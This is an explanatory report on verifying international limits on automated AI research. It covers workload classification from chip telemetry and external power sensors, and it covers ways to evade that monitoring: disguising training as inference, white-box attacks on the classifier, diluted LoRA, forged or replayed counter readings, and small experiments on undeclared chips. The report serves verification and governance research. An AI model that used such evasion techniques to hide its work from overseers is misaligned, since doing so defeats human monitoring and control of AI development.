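# Telling automated AI research apart from ordinary inference in data centers

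## What an inspector is asked to tell apart

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a computer chip is running from measurements such as its power draw, without reading the data it processes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe it as a way to distinguish AI development from AI deployment, and think it could play a valuable role in checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Using it to check an agreement to limit automated AI research would be harder. In automated AI research, AI systems take over the work of human researchers by proposing changes to models, writing the code to test them, running the tests and interpreting the results. Much of this work consists of running a finished model, which is also how AI companies serve their customers.

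A data center might have several thousand AI chips, all running copies of the same language model. On some chips, the model answers chat users. On others, it runs customer agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for outside customers, often software tasks, in a loop of reasoning, writing code, running it and reading the output. The company that built the model also uses it to run research agents, which use a similar loop to do AI research. The remaining chips produce rollouts, which are inference runs whose outputs the company scores and then uses to train a model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. An agreement might permit the chat service and customer agents but limit the research agents, and its drafters might disagree about how to treat rollouts. The verifier, the party that checks whether the company is complying with the agreement, would send an inspector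 to find out how much of each activity the data center is running.

All four workloads are inference, which means they run a model to produce outputs without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Training changes the weights in three steps. A forward pass runs data through the model to produce a prediction, a backward pass calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update adjusts the weights accordingly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts a backward pass at about twice as many operations as a forward pass. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token for inference and about 600 billion for training.

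Inference in a language model has two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. During decode, they produce the answer token by token and must fetch the weights from memory again at each step, so memory speed tends to limit them more than arithmetic speed does. The chips also keep intermediate results from earlier text in the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), which lets a model continue a conversation without processing that text again. A long prompt with a short answer therefore loads a chip differently from a short prompt with a long answer, and some of that difference is measurable from outside.

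### The loop of a research agent

Suppose a research agent is testing whether small language models learn faster with a new learning-rate schedule, the rule that sets how large the weight adjustments are at each stage of training. The test uses four kinds of machine.

The agent software, an ordinary program on an ordinary server, assembles a prompt from the instructions, the existing code and notes on earlier attempts. It sends the prompt to the model server, which consists of the AI chips that hold the weights. The model server runs prefill and then decode, producing reasoning followed by a command, such as one to edit a training script. The agent software forwards the command to a code-execution machine, an isolated computer that makes the edit and runs a quick test, often without any AI chip. If the test fails, the agent software adds the error message to the conversation and sends it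 back to the model server. The KV cache already covers the earlier text, so the chips prefill only the new lines before they decode a correction. An agent may repeat this part of the loop dozens of times.

Once the script works, the agent software submits it to the experiment cluster, a separate pool of AI chips. The cluster trains one small model with the old schedule and another with the new one. These runs may take minutes or days, during which the model server does no work for this agent and handles other requests. When the runs finish, the agent software sends the measurements to the model server, which outputs an interpretation and a proposal for the next experiment.

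Only the experiment cluster did any training here. The model server did only inference, and the two could be in different buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also distinguishes experiments from the inference in which AI systems think through ideas and write the code for experiments. A customer's agent repairing an online shop's checkout page would use the same model server, and quite possibly the same agent software and code-execution machines, but it would never use the experiment cluster.

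An inspector who watches only the experiment cluster and ignores the model server could miss some research. Experiments can be small. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two widely used open models, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common NVIDIA AI chip. Validating an idea at scale takes far more capacity, as Scher also points out, and is easier to notice. Other research involves no training. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, includes generating synthetic data and designing experiments in this category. If an agent spent its week comparing the answers of existing models, an inspector would find only inference on either set of chips.

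### Five questions

The inspector's task splits into five questions. The table gives the usual answers for the four workloads in the example.

| Question | Customer chat | Customer agent | Research agent | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this AI computing? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it training or inference? | Inference | Inference | Inference, apart from any training experiments it launches | Inference that feeds training |
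| Is it an agent? | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Is the agent doing AI research? | Not applicable | Usually not | Yes | Usually not, but it helps to build a model |
| For whom? | Outside user | Outside customer | Usually the AI company itself | The AI company itself |

Asking whether a chip is doing AI computing rules out jobs such as weather simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Most of the published testing has focused on whether the chip is doing training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari, for instance, designed their classifier to determine whether a monitored chip is being used for training. A research agent's model server runs inference, so even a perfect training detector would not flag it.

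Rollouts blur this distinction. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) separates inference at deployment, which serves a request, from inference during training, which produces data to train on. Ord notes that under the European Union's AI Act, inference during training counts towards a model's training compute. A regulator may therefore classify a computation as training even though the chip is running inference. The amounts are not trivial. Ord cites a report that xAI, when developing Grok 4, used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Network measurements might reveal the connection between rollouts and a training run, because updated weights have to be sent back to the chips that produce the rollouts.

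An inspector can tell to some extent whether a workload is an agent from its pattern of activity. An agent's conversations grow over many turns, its requests pause while code runs elsewhere, and the chips reuse cached text heavily. Customers' agents share all of these traits, so an inspector who has found an agent still does not know what it is working on.

The remaining questions, whether the agent is doing AI research and for whom, need separate answers because every combination occurs. An outside customer can have an agent work on a new neural network, and an AI company can have its own agent fix the payroll system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it, and names the automation of AI research and development as a high-value use of such systems. Internal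 deployment and automated research overlap a good deal, but a rule against one would not cover every case of the other.

### Form and purpose

Training a model involves work that inference does not. The backward pass adds arithmetic, the chips must keep intermediate results in memory until that pass has used them, and chips that train a model together must exchange results to keep their copies of the weights the same. Each of these uses power, memory or network capacity. A developer can try to mask this use, but cannot train the model in the ordinary way without doing the work. AI computing as a whole differs in form from most other computing for similar reasons.

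Research and customer service differ in purpose, but that need not change the computation. In the example, the model server performs about 200 billion operations per token, using the same weights in the same order, whether the token belongs to a recipe or a learning-rate schedule. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect chip activity to be largely "data agnostic", meaning that it looks much the same when a model answers a question about sports as when it answers one about cybersecurity.

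Content slightly affects how the hardware behaves, because many large models route each token through only part of the network, and which part depends on the token. This may help to separate poetry from programming. It is much less likely to separate an AI research agent from an ordinary coding agent when both write Python, use the same model and run the same test tools. The length of prompts and answers and the pauses between them also vary with the task, but research does not require a particular pattern. An operator could change the pattern, or other customers' workloads could come to share it.

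There is even less evidence of who the work is for. If a start-up with a paid account and the AI company's own research team send the same prompt, the computation is the same, and even the full text would not show which of them sent it. That information is in accounts, contracts and permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that an internal system may have fewer safeguards than an external one built on the same underlying model, as well as write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. An inspector can usefully look for these differences, but they are in the software around the model. Even an internal version with retrained weights performs the same arithmetic operations as the public one if its architecture is unchanged. Inspectors also get little outside help because, as Kwon and Casper stress, purely internal use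 generates none of the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a public product does.

### Why the matter arises now

Until 2026, most proposals for verifying AI agreements concerned large training runs. The focus shifted to automated AI research largely because of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories state that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then develop faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to "support an international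 effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

IFP responded with 23 policy proposals, and its interpretation of "pacing" makes the distinction between kinds of inference so important. Under that interpretation, policymakers would first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would shift computing power and staff from those activities to safety and resilience work, or to inference and new applications for the wider economy. The chips would still run at full load, many of them on the same models as before, so a verifier who could establish only that they were doing inference could not tell whether the company had shifted anything.

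IFP proposes publishing a breakdown of how companies divide their computing power among tasks and holding prize competitions for verification technology. One suggested prize topic is classifying workloads from telemetry, which measures how hardware behaves without recording the content it processes. IFP also describes metering devices for data centers that would record limited telemetry such as power draw. It considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It warns that without progress in verification, pacing AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

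How far automation has already come is disputed. IFP pointed out that, as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in the growth of AI capabilities. In November the evaluation organization METR reached a different result for one company. The main finding of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes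 about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

For an inspector, how METR reached this result matters as much as the result. By Lorica's account, a small team spent 11 weeks with internal performance data, training compute figures, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic had agreed to this work, and none of the evidence listed was a reading taken from a chip. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Under an agreement between rivals, inspectors would find it harder to get this much goodwill and access.

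### What classification of chip activity can enforce

How useful chip readings are depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids all new training, the inspector needs to tell training from inference, which is a difference in the kind of computation. Scher considers this case but notes that most realistic definitions of restricted research "would not be so simple to enforce" by classifying chip activity. To enforce a ban on research into more capable general-purpose models, for example, an inspector would need to know what an experiment is meant to find out, and power draw and memory traffic show little about that.

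Scher's catalog contains 28 candidate mechanisms, ranked within each group by informally weighing their advantages and drawbacks. Of the five that apply to declared chips, reviewing the code of training runs for novel methods ranks first, classifiers that examine the prompts and outputs of inference rank second, and broad monitoring of chip use for restricted experiments ranks fourth. Whistleblowers and intelligence work rank highest for covert projects. These rankings are judgements, and Scher ran no tests to support them. They still deserve attention because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard such an agreement would be to enforce.

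Scher and Thiergart consider an easier problem, classifying chip activity from power consumption and similar measures, and call it "likely difficult" when the suspected cheat is a well-resourced state. They add that it might become feasible if the inspected party granted temporary access to its code, since inspectors could then collect correctly labeled examples of the workloads they expect to meet. Training workloads would be easy to label, but labeling the work of research agents would first require deciding which tasks count as AI research. Improving the efficiency of a model server, for example, could reasonably be classified either way.

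### The dishonest tenant and the dishonest operator

Everything so far assumes that the readings are genuine, but that depends on who is cheating. The operator controls the data center's hardware and software, and a tenant rents computing time there. Rahman and Tajdari treat operators and tenants as separate threats.

A dishonest tenant controls the programs it runs, but not the underlying operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, or the hardware. It can change how its workload behaves, but it can't tamper with the operator's instruments. An honest operator can therefore supply its own chip readings, job schedules and customer account records as evidence. The tenant may respond by spreading the work over several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Rahman and Tajdari discuss this tactic for training runs that would otherwise exceed a reporting threshold,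 and note that catching it depends on each provider's ability to classify what its own chips are doing. Inference suits the tactic even better because, as Ord remarks, companies can distribute it across locations more easily than training, which benefits from having the chips together.

A dishonest operator is harder to deal with because it also controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari use NVML counters, the readings of power, temperature, clock speed and utilization that NVIDIA chips report through the NVIDIA Management Library. Their results hold against a dishonest operator only if the hardware guarantees that nobody can switch off or alter the counters, or feed the verifier invented readings. They acknowledge that software alone cannot enforce either condition.

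They see one constraint on hidden training that applies to tenants and operators alike: the backward pass has to run, and it uses energy. A research agent's inference requires no operation that customer inference lacks, so there is no extra energy use to hide and no need to slow the work down to hide it. An operator who wants to pass off research agents as customer agents would mainly have to falsify records about whose work it is. When the operator and the AI developer are one company, as with Google, which runs its own models in its own data centers, those records and the chip readings both come from that company. An inspector would need some measurement or document from outside the company to check them against.

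## Using chip counters to find training runs among inference

An inspector could most easily collect the readings that AI chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari use nine NVML counters. Two show what percentage of the time the processor and the memory are busy. Five give the memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, and the clock speeds of the processor and the memory. The last two give the volume of data the chip sends and receives over PCIe, the link to its host computer. Every NVIDIA chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip down.

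### How the classifier works

A monitoring program collects the nine readings every second and cuts the recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. The program calculates 166 features from the 270 numbers in each full window. Most are basic statistics, such as the average, maximum and spread of each counter. Some measure how closely a reading resembles the same reading 1 to 20 seconds earlier. Others capture how fast memory use is growing, how often the chip is idle, and whether its power draw rises and falls at regular intervals.

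Regular counter readings are a useful sign of training, which repeats the same step thousands of times on similar amounts of data. Power draw often rises and falls in a regular cycle, and memory use climbs at the start and levels off. Readings from customer inference tend to be less regular because they depend on when requests arrive and how long they are.

The features go into a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether its power draw repeats every few seconds, then votes for or against training. Rahman and Tajdari use 400 trees, each built from a different random selection of labeled examples. The forest combines the votes into a probability that the chip is training, and the program flags the window if this probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be changed without retraining the classifier, so a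 regulator looking for hidden training could set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider could set it high to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

The version described for deployment has two forests. The first uses all the features to detect whether the chip is doing AI work. If it is, the second classifies the work as training or inference. The second forest uses rhythms and changes over time rather than absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed, because levels differ between chip models and an operator can imitate them fairly easily.

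### Accuracy on familiar work

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. The recordings total about 117 hours of chip time. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and the researchers disguised 421 of those as something else. Another 352 were inference, mostly by language models, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

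For their main test, they divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. It classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. That error rate matters more when an inspector applies the classifier to thousands of chips.

These figures measure how well the classifier recognizes kinds of work it was trained on. The test runs were new, but its training examples could include other runs of the same workload or with the same disguise. When the researchers used only undisguised runs and withheld one whole workload from training at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%. Classifiers trained on eight of the chip models scored 100% on the ninth, except when the ninth was the B200, where the score was just under 100%. A classifier trained on a single consumer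 chip did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-center chips, so a verifier would need examples from a wide range of hardware.

Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier knows the chip model, which is hard to reconcile with a 3.06% false-positive rate. False positives come from inference and non-AI work, none of which they disguised, so those errors should have kept the accuracy below 100%. Perhaps the disguised examples made the classifier more likely to mistake undisguised inference for training in one test than in the other, but the paper does not explain the difference. An inspector would be wise to plan with the higher error rate.

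The recordings also lack the workloads that matter most for automated research. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test multi-user serving, in which one model answers many people at once, and they do not describe any runs with AI agents. They also used at most eight chips at a time. A busy model server handles many overlapping requests, and agents send it unusually long prompts. Nobody can tell from these tests how much of such work the classifier would flag as training, and it could be far more or less than 3%.

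### Five rounds of attack and defense

An operator who wants to hide training will change how it looks. Rahman and Tajdari therefore spent five rounds designing new disguises to exploit their classifier's weaknesses, retraining it on the results each time. This produced 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they withheld each family in turn and trained it on the others.

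| Round | Type of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining, disguise still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily training loads the chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
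| 4, several chips | Spreading disguised training over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Using full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Across all 20 families, the retrained classifier detected an average of 92.2% of unseen disguises, or 95.2% without the last round. Outside that round, it did worst when the operator kept the load on a single chip low, detecting 59%. It detected 80% when the operator continuously adjusted the load, and 87% when the operator mixed training with larger amounts of inference.

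Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, because the chips exchange results, which adds to the signs of training on each one. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognize traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have detected it through its effects on other readings.

Disguising a training run uses up computing time. In the most extreme mixture tested, the chip processed 20 batches of inference for every batch of training. If the batches are the same size and a training batch takes three times as long, training gets 3/23 of the chip's time, or about 13%, and a run takes nearly eight times as long as it would without the disguise. The operator loses less if it wanted the inference done anyway. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such losses make evasion uneconomic for the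 largest training runs. But a two-hour experiment on one chip could be stretched to 16 hours at very little expense.

The round-by-round results give detection rates but not the matching false-positive rates. A classifier that labeled every window as training would catch every disguised training run but be useless, so the detection rates alone do not show how much retraining the classifier increased false positives on genuine inference.

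### Who gets to see the classifier

White-box evasion means disguising a workload with full knowledge of how the detector works. In the fifth round, the attacker could study the classifier from the fourth and adjust its training to avoid detection, which succeeded up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other white-box disguises, the classifier detected 87.4% of disguised full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights of an existing model. It detected only 42.6% of disguised LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA already leaves a faint trace, and mixing it with inference makes the trace fainter. The 42.6% figure is rough because it averages only three variants.

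Rahman and Tajdari call this round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The comparison is reasonable for a cloud provider watching its tenants, because the provider can keep its classifier private. It fits an agreement between rival states poorly. Neither state would allow a monitoring program onto its most valuable chips without inspecting it, since the program might leak secrets or lead to false accusations. Each would also want to repeat the calculation behind any alarm. Both would therefore have the classifier from the start, and white-box evasion would be the normal case.

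The two states might publish the classifier but let the verifier choose at random, and in secret, which chips to check and when. This would hinder an operator who disguises training only when it expects a check, but not one who disguises it all the time. Frequent retraining of the classifier might help too, although both states would have to inspect each new version. Rahman and Tajdari want more white-box rounds, to learn whether resistance keeps improving or whether an attacker who has the classifier can always beat it. Until someone runs them, 43% to 87% is a better guide than 98.2% to how well this classifier would perform under an agreement between states.

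### Does the backward pass give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect defenders to win. Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference because of the backward pass, and by their reasoning about three times the energy. An operator can spread this energy use over time or do less training, but cannot avoid the extra energy.

The argument is sound for ordinary training, but NVML counters show an inspector how much power the chips draw, not how many tokens they process. Suppose a group of chips performs 3,200 trillion operations per second. With a model of 100 billion weights, it can process about 16,000 prompt tokens per second or train on about 5,300. If both jobs keep the chips equally busy, they may draw about the same power. To use the threefold difference in tokens directly, the inspector would need a trustworthy token count.

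Energy use also depends on more than the number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-center chip, and found that it varied about 25-fold. Most of the variation came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how those bits encode it. An operator can change the format, so a threefold difference in operations may not produce a threefold difference in energy use.

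Rahman and Tajdari found a similar problem with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. On an H100, they tried 286 settings for work other than training, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Prefill in a high-precision number format matched training almost exactly. They concluded that a detector has to follow the readings over time. The backward pass makes training harder to hide, but their classifier depends largely on patterns that usually accompany it, which an operator can change more freely.

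### An agent's experiments and its reasoning

The classifier cannot pick out a research agent's reading, reasoning and code-writing, which involve no backward pass. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the classifier would then flag customers' inference along with the agent's.

When the agent trains two small models to test its new learning-rate schedule, the classifier can detect that a chip is training, but not what the training is for. It would also flag a customer adapting a model to its own documents or a university class training its first network, and an agreement might well allow both.

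If a company generates rollouts on one group of chips and updates the weights on another, the classifier would probably label the first group as inference and the second as training. Some systems alternate between the two on the same chips. Their readings might resemble the mixtures of training and inference from the third round, even though nobody is trying to hide anything. The training runs that Rahman and Tajdari describe do not include reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how often the classifier would recognize it.

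How much research an inspector could find this way depends on the size of the experiments. The estimate that Scher cites comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which covers 36 innovations in pre-training. Barnett estimated the total operations and hardware capacity used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of the innovations.

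The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, shows how small these experiments can be. Barnett estimates that all the training in the original 2017 paper took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish that in about 28 hours.

Small experiments can sometimes be detected. Eight chips is also the largest group that Rahman and Tajdari tested, and when the chips worked together on one model, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training. When disguised jobs ran on a single chip, it missed an average of 6.2%, even without white-box attacks. A single chip would have been enough for the transformer, given a day or so. The larger experiments in Barnett's other half should be easier to spot because their chips communicate so much, but nobody has tested this classifier on them.

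Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which a developer can check with a few forward and backward passes because the results should be identical. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Barnett estimates that ZeRO, a method for dividing the memory needs of training among many chips, needed 50,000 trillion operations per second, the capacity of roughly 50 H100s. An inspector might see only a short burst of training on many chips, or no training at all if the change sped up only inference.

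Barnett's figures understate the computing power that research uses, which helps the inspector. They cover only the experiments reported in successful papers, and leave out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. Each failed experiment gives the inspector another chance to detect the research. Experiments are also growing, with the hardware they use roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. However, Barnett did not study post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and expects researchers to get by with smaller experiments if computing power becomes scarce, as it would under an agreement that restricted research.

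This applies only to chips the inspector can monitor. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. A company could run its agents' reasoning on declared chips, where it looks like any other inference, and run the small experiments on a few undeclared ones.

### More detailed counters

NVIDIA also makes a debugging tool, Nsight Compute, that records much more than NVML does. It can count operations and memory accesses within each kernel, one of the many small programs that make up a job on the chip. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such counts to check which model is running without reading its weights or the users' prompts. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it uses 24 counters to separate families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy.

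The software published with the paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, only checks whether a model is at least as large, or at most as large, as its operator claims. The number of operations in a kernel depends on the model's dimensions, so the software can look for a model that would fit the readings but contradict the claim. Its tests use claimed sizes 25% below and 25% above the true size, and include cases where an attacker splits the model's layers into smaller pieces to make the model look smaller.

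Checking model size could help enforce a rule about which models a data center may run. The check might reveal that a company's research agents were using a much larger model than its customers were, but the readings would match if both used the same model.

Detailed counters are also slow to collect. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave adds 1,200–5,300% to running time, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 13 and 54 seconds. No commercial service could accept that delay on every request. Occasional checks would be practical, since checking one request in a thousand would add at most about 5% to total computing time. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes another solution, a monitor built into the chip that reads performance counters alongside the main computation with very little slowdown. The monitor was designed to detect tampering, which it does by comparing the readings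 with stored readings from a trusted run. Using it would require manufacturing new chips.

More detail also raises the risk to trade secrets, and even the basic NVML counters can be used to identify a model. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it never accesses a model's weights, data or settings. But *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Energon, that inferred a model's family and some of its settings from NVML power and temperature readings. Another attack, Veiled Pathways, used NVML readings of PCIe traffic to identify the language model another tenant was running on the same chip. In response to Energon, NVIDIA recommended that operators disable telemetry when they divide a chip among tenants or use its confidential-computing mode, which shields a tenant's data from the operator. Being able to identify models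 might help an inspector, but it would also give operators a sound security reason to turn off the counters the inspector needs.

### Forged and reused readings

Instead of disguising a training run, a dishonest operator can leave it unchanged and falsify the readings. NVML readings pass from the chip through its firmware and driver to the monitoring program, and then over a network to the verifier. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Even the H100 has no sealed log of its past activity. An operator could also send the verifier genuine readings recorded earlier, during permitted work. Either method could defeat even a perfect classifier without slowing the training down.

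Rahman and Tajdari say a trustworthy system needs three protections. The monitoring program must read the counters through a route that the operator's software cannot alter, for example inside a protected part of the chip's firmware. The chip must sign the readings with a secret key built into the hardware, and include a fresh random number from the verifier in each reply so that the operator cannot pass off old readings as new. The computer must also check at startup that the monitoring program and the classifier are the agreed versions, because the operator could otherwise install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

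Kimpson and colleagues note that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, or monitoring firmware that can be verified as unaltered. Today's security features may not be a strong enough basis for building them. Monfared and colleagues list several successful attacks on protected areas of processors, some of them cheap, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. A state that operates the data center would have physical access to the chips for years. A power meter outside the chip could expose some false power readings, but it could not check the other counters.

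Monfared and colleagues therefore ask what a verifier could learn without trusting the host or the chip. Their verifier sends the chip a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took, instead of reading counters. A chip busy with other work should take longer to answer. They tried three kinds of calculation: a search for a number that meets a set condition, a chain of steps that must be done in order, and a multiplication of very large matrices. All three slowed down when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Running these tests continuously used extra power and reduced the number of tokens the model could produce.

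In their fourth test, the verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that uses all of it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the calculation has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of test data, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which the verifier could easily notice. A model with 72 billion weights did not fit beside the data and caused a visible delay. The test needs almost no extra power, but 60 gigabytes is most of the memory on a typical H100, and a chip serving customers would seldom have that much free.

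Monfared and colleagues did not set alarm thresholds or measure error rates. They ran the tests alongside inference but did not try to distinguish inference from training. Their method cannot distinguish one H100 from another, so it cannot prove which chip did the work. An inspector might use the memory test on chips that an operator has declared idle, since these should have spare memory and the operator would have to explain a late answer. On a model server, a delay would show only that the chip was busy, which the operator had already declared.

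## Measuring power from outside the chip

A verifier who distrusts the operator's software can put a sensor on the chip's power cable. The readings go straight to the verifier's own equipment, so the operator can't forge them in a driver or substitute an old recording. The operator can change them only by changing the electrical load, usually by running the work differently, which tends to slow the work down.

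Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested the idea on a single H200, an NVIDIA data-center chip. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the chip's auxiliary power cable. The coil is a loop of wire that responds to the changing magnetic field around a current. It detects only changes in the current that happen more than 34 times a second, so it can't measure a steady current.

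### Why training leaves a dip

A training step begins with a forward pass and a backward pass. Both consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. In most of Gargiulo and Kulp's full fine-tuning runs, each step processed eight texts of 512 tokens, or 4,096 tokens. The two passes take about six operations per weight for each token, so they take roughly 25,000 operations per weight in each step.

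The optimizer update that follows needs perhaps 10 or 20 operations per weight. But for each weight, the chip has to fetch the current value, the correction from the backward pass and usually some running averages of earlier corrections, then write the new values back. The arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for memory, so the ripple in the current weakens briefly and returns when the next forward pass begins. Inference has no optimizer update, and Gargiulo and Kulp found this dip to be the most recognizable sign of training.

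### Results on seventeen models

The main dataset has 930 traces, each a five-second recording of the current. Of these, 170 are of inference and 510 are of training, all from 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The training traces cover full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and gradient accumulation, which combines the results of several small batches before each update. The other 250 traces come from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and leaving the chip idle.

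Gargiulo and Kulp used two random forests in sequence, as Rahman and Tajdari did. The forests use 30 features, most of which describe how the ripple is spread across frequencies. None depends on the overall strength of the signal. On models left out of its training data, the detector sorted 97% of traces correctly into training, inference and non-AI work. Labeling every trace as training would have been correct for 55% of them.

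The coil's output was sampled about 10 million times a second, but the detector was still about 95% accurate at 38,000 readings a second. At two bytes per reading, the slower rate produces less than 7 gigabytes of data per chip per day, compared with 1.7 terabytes for the faster one. Operators might also find the slower rate easier to accept, because it would probably reveal less about their models and users. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text, but they did not measure how much a slower rate would reduce this leakage.

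### Four disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference, using four methods on all seventeen models. On four of the models, they measured how much the disguises reduced training throughput compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

| Disguise | Training throughput lost | Detected by a detector trained only on ordinary traces | Detected after training on the other three disguises |
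|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimizer update into pieces, with inference in between | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling the training | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Diluting training with decoy inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluting low-rank adaptation with decoy inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The detection figures are 95% intervals across the models. Even the disguise that reduces training speed the most, by 69%, makes a run take only a little over three times as long, which a small experiment could easily tolerate.

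Diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect, as it had been for Rahman and Tajdari. A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts every one. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and trains two narrow grids whose product is added to it. If these measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. With so few numbers to adjust, the optimizer update is short. In the diluted version, it took up about 1% of a five-second trace, so it hardly affected the detector's features, which are calculated over the whole trace.

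Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the dip. It compares the ripple in its weakest 20 milliseconds with the typical level for the trace. In diluted LoRA, the ripple usually fell by about 68%, and a fall of 32% was enough to pass this test in the detector trained on the other disguises. An idle chip also produces a dip, but one filled with high-frequency noise, so the rule's second test requires more than half of the remaining signal to lie below 10,000 cycles per second. If a trace passes both tests, the rule changes its label from inference to training. This raised detection of diluted LoRA from 48–88% to 98–100%.

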